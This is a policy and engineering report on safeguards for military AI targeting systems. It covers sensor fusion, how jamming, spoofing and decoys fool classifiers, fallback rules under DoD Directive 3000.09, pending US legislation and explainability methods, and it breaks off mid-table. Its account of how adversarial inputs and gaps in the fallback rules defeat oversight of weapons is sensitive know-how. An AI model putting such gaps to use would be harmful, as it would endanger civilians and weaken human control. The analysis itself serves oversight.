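# Technical safeguards for military AI: explanations, sensor disagreement and fallback to human control

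## How AI targeting and warning systems work and where safeguards fit

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, guide weapons, and interpret data from the radars and satellites that warn of an attack. Many newer systems rely on machine learning. Engineers give a model many labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, instead of writing rules for telling a tank from a tractor. The model can then sort far more imagery and radio traffic than a staff of analysts could, but it can also make errors that nobody can trace to a line of code.

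Two kinds of safeguard are meant to limit such errors. Explainability requirements oblige the builder to let relevant people learn why the system produced a given output. A failsafe switches the system to a preset action, such as holding fire or asking an operator, when a check fails, for instance because two sensors give conflicting readings or the data are too poor to judge.

Military use of these systems is growing. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, cites press reports that American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran and that Anthropic's language model Claude was built into it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine in April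 2026 that allows greater use of AI in designating targets.

### From signal to action

Suppose a missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood and a radar satellite passes overhead. The satellite sends microwave pulses and records the echoes, and software combines echoes from many points along the orbit into one sharp picture. This technique, synthetic aperture radar, works at night and through cloud. Its pictures are hard to read by eye, because grainy speckle covers them and a vehicle looks little like it does in a photograph. An analyst needs special training to check a target-recognition program's answer against the raw picture.

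The next stage is detection. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design to a 1993 proposal by Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. A fast prescreening step removes the parts of the scene that obviously hold no target. A discrimination step then examines the rest more closely to separate likely targets from natural clutter, and a classifier identifies the target's category or even its model (a Boeing 737 rather than an Airbus A330, for example). An object removed in prescreening never reaches the later steps, so explanations and human review at those steps cannot recover it.

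In a larger system, tracking and fusion often come between detection and the final label. Tracking links detections over time into the path of one object. If the launcher drives under trees, the tracker estimates the launcher's position from its last known speed and direction, and the estimate gets worse with every second without a new detection. When two vehicles cross paths, the tracker can swap them, leaving an analyst's earlier identification attached to the wrong vehicle.

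Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers civilian cars, but military systems have much the same parts. An encoder for each sensor turns its readings into numerical features, a fusion step merges them, and a final stage outputs the detected objects or a map of distances. The paper's five models merge at different stages, which affects safety. Early merging lets a faint radar echo support a blurred image, but it leaves only one answer, and it is hard to tell which sensor that answer depends on. Late merging keeps a separate result for each sensor, so a check can compare them. For example, suppose radar puts the launcher 1,000 metres from a road junction and a camera puts it at 1,200. A fusion step that simply averages them reports 1,100 metres, where neither sensor found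 anything.

Military fusion can draw on many more than two sensors. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir, takes in satellite, radar and acoustic data, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Classification then attaches a label to the fused object, usually with a confidence score, such as "launcher, 0.93". How informative that score is depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

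*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, uses a hypothetical system to show how a label becomes a recommendation. The system merges intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and civilians' posts about troop movements. It gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and requests strike options. Then new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, and the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already nearby. The revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the target's escape against greater danger to bystanders. People make every formal choice in this example, but they do so under a deadline and from a list that the software has already filtered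 and ordered.

The last step in the chain is action. Some weapons carry their own sensor and repeat part of the chain in flight, so an error can also occur after the person has decided.

### What the person still decides

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than by how sophisticated the software is. There is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, but the operator's role is a useful way to sort the systems here too.

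A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, and people choose both the target and the attack. Wood and colleagues describe one such system, Israel's Lavender, as a database that scores individuals on phone records, social connections and changes of residence, and ranks them by how likely they are to pose a threat. A semi-autonomous weapon acts later in the targeting chain. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2023) defines it in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, as a weapon that, once activated, is meant to engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous because a person picks the target and the missile guides itself to it.

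Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The operator still decides whether, where and for how long to switch it on. Some of these weapons let an operator watch an attack and stop it, and DoD classes these as operator-supervised. In an early-warning system, which has no weapon of its own, satellites and radars detect a possible missile launch and software estimates where the missile is heading. Officers and political leaders decide whether to believe the warning and how to respond.

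Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to lethal force, whereas one by a decision-support system does harm only if somebody acts on it. This favours decision support, provided that the person really checks the identification. Decision-support systems can also influence the choice of objectives and the drafting of target lists, while autonomous weapons operate only once a mission is under way.

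The same machine can fall into two classes, depending on how it is used. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission cycle alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Changing the procedure could therefore remove the human decision without any new engineering. The article also describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether hunting for individual tanks would still carry out the operator's choice.

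### Where a safeguard can act

Different safeguards belong at different points on the chain. In the table below, abstention means that a model declines to answer, usually after which the case is referred to a person. Handover means that a task passes from machine to person during operation.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of sensors | Before or during fusion | Readings of the same object from sensors that a single event cannot mislead together |
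| Abstention | Classification | A confidence score that drops when the model is likely to be wrong |
| Explanation | Between recommendation and decision | An account of what really drove the output, and a reader with time to use it |
| Default action | After any failed check | A state that is safer than carrying on |
| Handover | At the decision or during the weapon's flight | A working link, usable data and an operator who understands the situation |

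Comparison and abstention only signal a possible problem. Someone must decide in advance what the system does next, because even a good detector gives no protection if the default action is bad. An explanation can stop an action only if a person reads it and responds. In a fully autonomous engagement nobody reads it in time, so it is useful only for testing beforehand and investigation afterwards.

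### Why the battlefield is hard for learned models

Jamming overwhelms a radio link, navigation signal or radar with interference. It can blind a sensor or cut the connection between a weapon and its operator. It is often noticeable because a receiver can measure a rise in noise or the loss of a signal, and a failsafe can respond to either.

Spoofing feeds false signals to a sensor or receiver, which processes them as genuine. A spoofed navigation receiver may report a strong signal, no fault and a precise position that is many kilometres off, so a check on signal quality will not catch the error. Only a comparison with a source the enemy has not falsified, such as a drone's own motion sensors or a view of the ground, is likely to expose it.

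A decoy can cause a targeting error even when the sensors work correctly. A camera pointed at an inflatable tank accurately records the shape of a tank, and a second camera will record the same shape. Extra sensors help only if they measure a property that the decoy does not copy, such as heat. Small changes to a real object can also cause a model to misidentify it. ARI cites experiments in which strips of tape on a stop sign led an image-recognition system to label it, with high confidence, as a speed limit sign.

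Data may also arrive damaged, late or not at all. Smoke or foliage can hide part of a vehicle, an impact can knock a camera out of alignment, and a database may still list last year's occupant of a building. Many classifiers label any input they receive, even half an image. Gaps are rarely random in war, because opponents try hardest to hide what matters most.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and it can occur without any enemy action. Maven's image-recognition component was first trained on data from American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East. According to ARI, when US staff tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. The quantity of training data is a poor guide to how well a model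 will handle new conditions. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues convert to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film. The conversion is a little unfair, since engineers probably chose the frames with care, but neither figure shows how many seasons, landscapes and vehicle types the frames cover.

ARI writes that neither the operator nor the system can flag such errors in real time. Elsewhere in the same paper, it says only that neither can do so consistently, which is easier to defend.

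DoD counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of "failure", along with coding errors and human mistakes. By that definition, a weapon that works exactly as built may still have failed if it hits a decoy.

### The two errors

A system can act on a false target or fail to act on a real one. With a given model and data, a safeguard that makes one of these errors rarer will generally make the other more common.

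Raising a targeting system's confidence threshold reduces false flags but misses more launchers. In a hypothetical region, 50 of 1,000 objects are launchers and the rest are harmless. With a low threshold, the system flags 45 launchers and 95 harmless objects, so about a third of its flags are correct. With a high threshold, it flags 30 launchers and 10 harmless objects, so three quarters of its flags are correct, but it misses 20 launchers instead of 5. If the enemy adds 50 decoys that the model cannot tell from launchers, the system at the high threshold also flags 30 decoys, and the share of correct flags drops to 43%. Raising the threshold further would remove launchers and decoys at the same rate.

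The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *F* the harm of acting on a false target and *M* the harm of failing to act on a real one. Acting does less expected harm than holding back when (1 − *p*) × *F* is smaller than *p* × *M*, which means *p* must be greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If acting on a false target is nine times as bad as failing to act on a real one, the system should act only when *p* is above 0.9. If a ship's crew faces an incoming missile and failing to fire is four times as bad as wasting a shot, the threshold is 0.2. The rule works only if the model's score is a true probability and somebody can put numbers on *F* and *M*. Distribution shift can make the score wrong without any obvious sign, and it is doubtful that anybody can put a number on the harm of civilian deaths or nuclear war.

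DoD openly accepts some risk of unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to hit, so that it can still engage targets. Its directive calls for an acceptable level of these engagements and adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Referring a decision to a person also involves a trade-off, because a real target may escape during the review.

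Referral may also achieve less than it seems to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect this bias to be strongest when a system combines several analytical steps into a single recommendation and events move fast. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the person can become a passive approver. In the example above, an analyst who approves every flag adds a delay and a sign-off but removes none of the 40 false targets from the list.

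### Stopping on failure and continuing to work

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it stops safely when something fails, and fail-operational if it must keep working. For example, a railway signal that loses power can turn red, which makes the trains wait. An airliner needs a second flight computer in case the first fails, because it cannot safely shut down in the air.

Some military systems can safely stop when a check fails and others cannot, and sometimes one weapon has functions of both kinds. A drone circling in search of a target can usually break off with little harm. But if a ship's missile defence shuts down under attack, the crew is left exposed, and if a warning radar goes silent, a careless operator may assume it has detected nothing. One answer is to split the functions, so that after a failed check the system keeps navigating and tracking but is no longer allowed to fire.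 This does not suit a missile in its last second of flight, because it will come down somewhere even if it aborts.

There is disagreement about whether a "fail-safe" should stop a weapon that loses its operator or let it finish the mission alone. DoD requires that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the limits its commanders intended either end the engagement or obtain further operator input. Wood and colleagues use "fail-safe" for onboard autonomy that takes over when the enemy cuts the link, so that the mission can still succeed. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module for this purpose.

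The case for the second design comes from the conditions in which human checks are weakest. Forces want autonomy when there is too much data for people to read, too little time for them to decide, or no radio link to reach them. ARI observes that in these same conditions current models are most fragile and operators are most inclined to defer to them, so the arguments for and against full autonomy start from the same facts. When an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

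An operator can also lack time, reliable data and a working link all at once. Jamming that makes a drone's position uncertain may also cut its connection to the operator. If smoke or damage has degraded the camera image, restoring the link would give the operator the same poor image that the software had already failed on.

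## What military rules require on explanations and fallback

When jamming cuts a weapon's link or smoke degrades its camera image, what the weapon does next depends on choices that engineers and officials made long before. In the United States, the main public rules for those choices are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

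### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. An unarmed surveillance drone is therefore exempt even if its software finds the target that a missile later hits. On an ordinary reading, a decision-support system running on a computer at headquarters is also exempt.

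DoD's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator, but it is unclear whether a separate program that does this for several weapons counts as part of any of them. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much of the targeting chain under the directive.

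For now, decision-support software falls under DoD's more general AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates. An analyst could have that understanding without knowing why the program ranked a particular building first.

### The explainability clause

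Paragraph 1.2.a of the directive requires designers to choose appropriate technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This covers technologies and data sources, not individual outputs, and it is the personnel who must be able to explain them. A manufacturer could plausibly comply with good documentation of the model's training images, test results and known weaknesses. The clause does not clearly require the weapon to show a reason next to each target.

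DoD does not define "relevant personnel" either. The term could cover test engineers, accident investigators or operators, who need very different information. An investigator can spend a week on a log file, while the crew of an air-defence battery may have only seconds to decide.

The design also has to be "appropriate" and consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of outsiders interfering with the system. It is reasonable to demand more of a missile than of a radio jammer, but the directive doesn't specify how much explanation each level of danger requires.

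The directive also has no measure of explainability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one supplier's display highlights part of an image within a second, but the highlighted part is what drove the classification in only 60% of cases. A second supplier's explanation is faithful in 95% of cases but takes four minutes to read. An evaluator with only the directive could not say whether either display passes. Evaluators would also want to know whether the explanations help operators catch mistakes, which they would have to establish empirically, however explainability is defined.

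DoD leaves the missing detail to later guidance. The under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief digital and AI officer are to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. The assessment framework for AI models that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 defence act could also include a measure.

The same paragraph also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off and "transparent feedback on system status". A status display could warn that satellite navigation has dropped out or that the radar and the camera disagree. During an engagement, such a warning would probably help operators more than an account of the training data. DoD does not list what the status display must include.

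### The fallback clause

Under the directive's main failsafe, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The rule covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

In a hypothetical example, an operator sends a drone to attack radar vehicles inside a square ten kilometres on each side, for no more than 30 minutes.

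- After 30 minutes the drone has found nothing. The rule plainly applies, and the drone must break off or ask.
- Jamming blocks satellite navigation, and the drone can no longer confirm that it is inside the square. The rule arguably applies, provided that the designers treat an unknown position as a failure to stay within the area.
- Spoofing moves the drone four kilometres outside the square while its receiver reports a position inside. The drone has broken its limits, but its software has no reason to act.
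- The drone is inside the square and on time. Its radar indicates a vehicle, but its heat camera shows something as cold as the surrounding ground. No limit has necessarily failed, so the rule may not apply at all.

The directive has no specific rule for the fourth case, a sensor conflict. A commander or designer could make agreement between the sensors one of the weapon's "operational constraints", a phrase broad enough to allow this, but neither is required to.

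Other provisions come close to addressing sensor disagreement. Designers must make AI resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing, and the "governable" principle calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. These goals do not specify how large a disagreement should count as a conflict, which sensor should prevail or what the weapon should do next. Leaving those details open is defensible, since a threshold that suits a ship's gun could be useless for a torpedo, but each programme then has to write its own rule, usually where outsiders cannot read it.

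The word "or" in the fallback clause also lets the designer choose between ending the engagement and asking the operator, and only asking requires a radio link. If jamming has cut the link, a weapon built only to ask must wait, and the directive does not state how long it may wait or what it should do meanwhile.

It is also unclear when a weapon that has lost a permission may regain it. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, proposes that a system should lose a permission immediately when the supporting evidence degrades and regain it slowly ("Contract immediately, but recover deliberately"). The article correctly presents this rule as compatible with Directive 3000.09, but the directive would equally allow a much quicker recovery.

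DoD counts jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, but it does not accept a weapon that avoids these failures by never engaging. A designer who wants a weapon to abort at the first sign of doubt therefore has to consider the missions that would fail as a result. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of unintended engagements. It assigns oversight of work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering.

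### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

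AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an unofficial plain-text copy of the directive, lists what the officials must check. Before development, they must verify that the design will end an engagement or obtain operator input if it cannot stay within its limits. Before fielding, they check the test results, training, interface and legal review, and confirm that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment and data inputs that could lead to failures. Explainability is not a separate item on either list and is covered only indirectly, through the requirement that AI be consistent with the ethical principles.

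A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is awkward for machine learning because DoD also wants proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unwanted behaviour, and the directive does not define when a series of quick corrections adds up to a different algorithm.

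Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack

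Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary acquisition process and must meet the explainability and fallback clauses. But operators of weapons in the second group have the least time to read an explanation or take back control. Exempting this group is understandable because the attack is already under way, the targets are objects such as incoming missiles, and the consequences of not firing are serious. The exemption is least convincing where crewed aircraft fly nearby, because the directive's word for equipment, "materiel", also covers aircraft.

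The third group is newer. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told the news site Breaking Defense that the exemption makes it easier to arm a ground robot, because a weapon that protects the robot from other equipment can avoid the review.

In cases of urgent military need, any one of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers the approvals and the checklist but not paragraph 1.2.a, which still requires the weapon to end the engagement or seek operator input when it cannot keep to its limits. The waiver does remove the independent check that the weapon meets this requirement.

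Senior approval is different from human approval of each strike. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite an American requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. That flexibility lets one policy cover both a missile interceptor and an armed drone, but it also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

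### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, had a narrower fallback clause than the 2023 version and no explainability clause. It also included an explicit rule for lost communications, which the 2023 version omits.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that trigger fallback | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
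| Explainability | No clause | Technologies and data sources explainable by relevant personnel |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Lost communications | Explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific rule |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption from senior review | Exemption for supervised weapons that target equipment |
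| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

Under the 2012 rule, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could avoid senior review only if they were designed not to select and engage new targets by themselves when communications were degraded or lost. They could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already chosen. A weapon that did not meet this condition could still go to the senior officials for approval, although people sometimes remember the rule as an outright ban on new targets after a lost link.

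The 2023 definitions partly make up for the omission. Under them, a weapon intended to pick its own targets once its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs senior review anyway. But because the definitions depend on intent, they don't cover a semi-autonomous weapon that chooses new targets by accident when its link fails. The old rule required engineers to design specifically against this. That protection now has to come from the general clauses on robustness and fallback.

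Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, noticed that DoD had also removed the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of these weapons. The edit is less alarming than it looks because, as the group pointed out, the new text defines an operator as a person.

The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" may weaken the requirement or may just be honest, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a learned model will behave against an inventive enemy. Jamming, spoofing and decoys were already in the 2012 definition of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group. The waiver's wording is looser than before, but a waiver probably does not remove the legal reviews, because a separate paragraph of the 2023 version still requires them.

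### The update that the president ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year.

In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. No public report of a revised directive had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it. The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan to bring a new four-star command for drones and other uncrewed systems to initial operating capability by October 2027.

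The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might favour. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition fits well with failsafes. The list does not include explainability, so a revision could keep the current clause or drop it without contradicting the memorandum.

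The president also ordered agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under this order, a manufacturer could still build in a failsafe that makes a weapon hold fire, but it could not keep an off switch for itself. The order followed a dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

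The White House justifies moving fast by arguing that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals developed AI weapons with little regard for human oversight. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy could deliberately trick a poorly tested weapon into hitting an ally's people, hoping that the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. If he is right, a weak check on spoofed data could harm the United States beyond the engagement itself.

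Just Security takes a position between the two, arguing that the directive needs clearer definitions but not a complete overhaul. It calls on DoD to specify how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group". The fallback clause also depends on this, because a weapon cannot detect that it has strayed from the operator's choice unless that choice has been stated precisely.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

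Congress could put some of these rules into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to:

- let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack
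- include failsafes that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate provision would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The record-keeping rule is more concrete than the directive's explainability clause because an inspector can check whether a record exists. However, a record mainly helps after an attack, and it is not obvious what "logic" a manufacturer would store for a neural network. Even with a log of every input and score, an investigator might not be able to tell why a score was high.

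The manual-control rule draws on ideas from several senators. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), calls for failsafes that allow manual control when systems are "degraded, jammed, spoofed" or otherwise under attack. These are some of the conditions in which manual control is hardest to provide. The bill requires it only "to the maximum extent practicable", which is realistic but leaves a lot of room for argument about what is practicable. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee took substantial portions of Kelly's bill, but that the committee's text more closely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

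A U.S. Senate bill text (2026) that Coons published in June sorts weapons into two levels to make "appropriate" human judgment less vague. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they do not act as designed, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate to high risk. Two levels are easy to administer but coarse. A ship's defensive gun and a long-range attack drone could both fall under Level 2, although holding fire is safe for the drone and could be fatal for the ship's crew.

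Supporters of the Senate rules want a person to be answerable for each use of force. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told the Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to fears of legal and ethical exposure if an autonomous system killed civilians without a clear human decision-maker. The committee still largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds.

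Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes an amendment in the House committee's version that would require updated policy for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The amendment covers target development and engagement recommendations, so it would directly address decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out.

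The full House passed its bill on July 22. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House bill and its own draft. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day and had not settled all their differences. The provisions described above come from the June drafts, which negotiators were free to change or drop, so they should not yet be read as law.

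### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, and a group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. The United Nations wanted a legally binding agreement by 2026, but a conference in Geneva in November 2026 extended the experts' work to 2028 and left open whether any instrument they produce will be binding.

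CRS reports that a growing number of governments and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned, mainly on ethical grounds. A binding treaty would also have a practical advantage over Directive 3000.09, because a single defence ministry could not rewrite it in 90 days. Sceptics worry that rivals might sign a treaty and then ignore it, and compliance would be hard to verify. For example, an inspector could not tell from the hardware of Anduril's Altius drones alone whether a force lets them attack without an operator's approval.

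The negotiators also disagree about what they are regulating. Just Security lists "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" among the terms in use, and governments often use them interchangeably. The differences could affect fallback. A rule requiring continuous human control would seem to mean that a drone must stop when its link fails, whereas the American standard could allow it to continue if commanders had judged the risk acceptable before launch.

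## How a system explains a targeting recommendation

Directive 3000.09 leaves open who its "relevant personnel" are, but operators, commanders, engineers and investigators each need something different from an explanation.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that soldiers often have little chance to seek outside information or help before deciding, so a mark on the image or a few words is probably the most an operator can use. A commander approving a planned strike needs to know what evidence supports the identification, how old it is and whether the pieces are really independent. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, stress that commanders remain legally responsible for verifying targets, whatever technology they use. An engineer looking for a fault cares less about one image than about a pattern across thousands. An investigator has to reconstruct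 what the system received and produced at the time, though the software may have been updated several times since.

All of them need the explanation to be faithful, meaning it reflects what actually drove the output. A plausible explanation merely matches what a person would expect. The difference matters most when the label is wrong, because a convincing explanation can hide the error. A confidence score is not an explanation, since it gives the strength of a label but no reason for it.

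### A label that comes from the trees

Suppose a timber lorry stands at the edge of a wood, and a classifier labels its radar image "launcher". In the training images, nearly every launcher stood beside trees and nearly every lorry on open ground, so the model learned to recognise the trees. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026), a paper for military readers, explains why such errors are to be expected. A classifier learns which label is most probable given its training data and has no separate knowledge of what makes something a launcher.

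Experiments on real radar images suggest that this happens. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested a modern network on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles that has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years. The network identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, vehicle included, and retrained the network on the strip of ground that remained. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, the network scored 63.3% without the vehicle, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

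Because Shaya retrained the network on blanked images, these figures show how much information the background contains, not how much an ordinary network relies on it. Testing in new scenes gives better evidence of reliance. Networks trained in two simple scenes scored only 22.8% in three cluttered new ones, while networks given only the vehicle scored 30.8%, so the background made the results worse. Starting from a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not help. With the vehicle removed, that model scored four to six points higher than the ordinary network.

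### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the result. Its inputs are the image, the trained model and the label to explain. The simplest version computes a gradient for every pixel, which is how much the "launcher" score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and displays the size of the change. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the coarser grid of features in one of the network's last layers. It weights each feature by how strongly it affects the score, adds up the weighted features and stretches the resulting grid over the image.

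In the lorry example, a good heat map would highlight the trees, which an operator could see at a glance. Shaya cites an earlier study in which Grad-CAM indicated that a radar classifier with 97.6% accuracy relied on the surroundings for six of the ten MSTAR vehicles.

The map marks an area of the image but does not explain why it mattered. If the glow covers both the trees and the lorry's cab, the operator cannot tell which mattered. Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes such overlaps common. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) proposes a sharper method for radar because existing maps leave out parts of the relevant region and lose detail on the target. Some false cues have no location. If the launcher images came from a radar with a slightly different setting, the whole picture might be a little brighter, with no particular spot for the map to colour.

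An engineer can learn more about a classifier from many saliency maps than from one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into segments, such as a tree or a road, averages the saliency values within each segment and compares the averages across a dataset. In tests, this exposed planted false cues that appeared in only a small fraction of the images and hardly affected accuracy.

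### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the score. A common way to calculate it is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. For feature *i* out of *n* features, the formula is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

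The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the features in *S* are visible. The second bracket is the amount feature *i* adds to the score when it joins *S*, and the first is a weight that treats every order of adding the features equally.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided radar images into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background. The scores below, which are invented, cover the same three features for the lorry.

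| Visible regions | "Launcher" score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Vehicle | 2 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Background | 5 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 3 |
| Vehicle and background | 8 |
| Shadow and background | 6 |
| All three | 9 |

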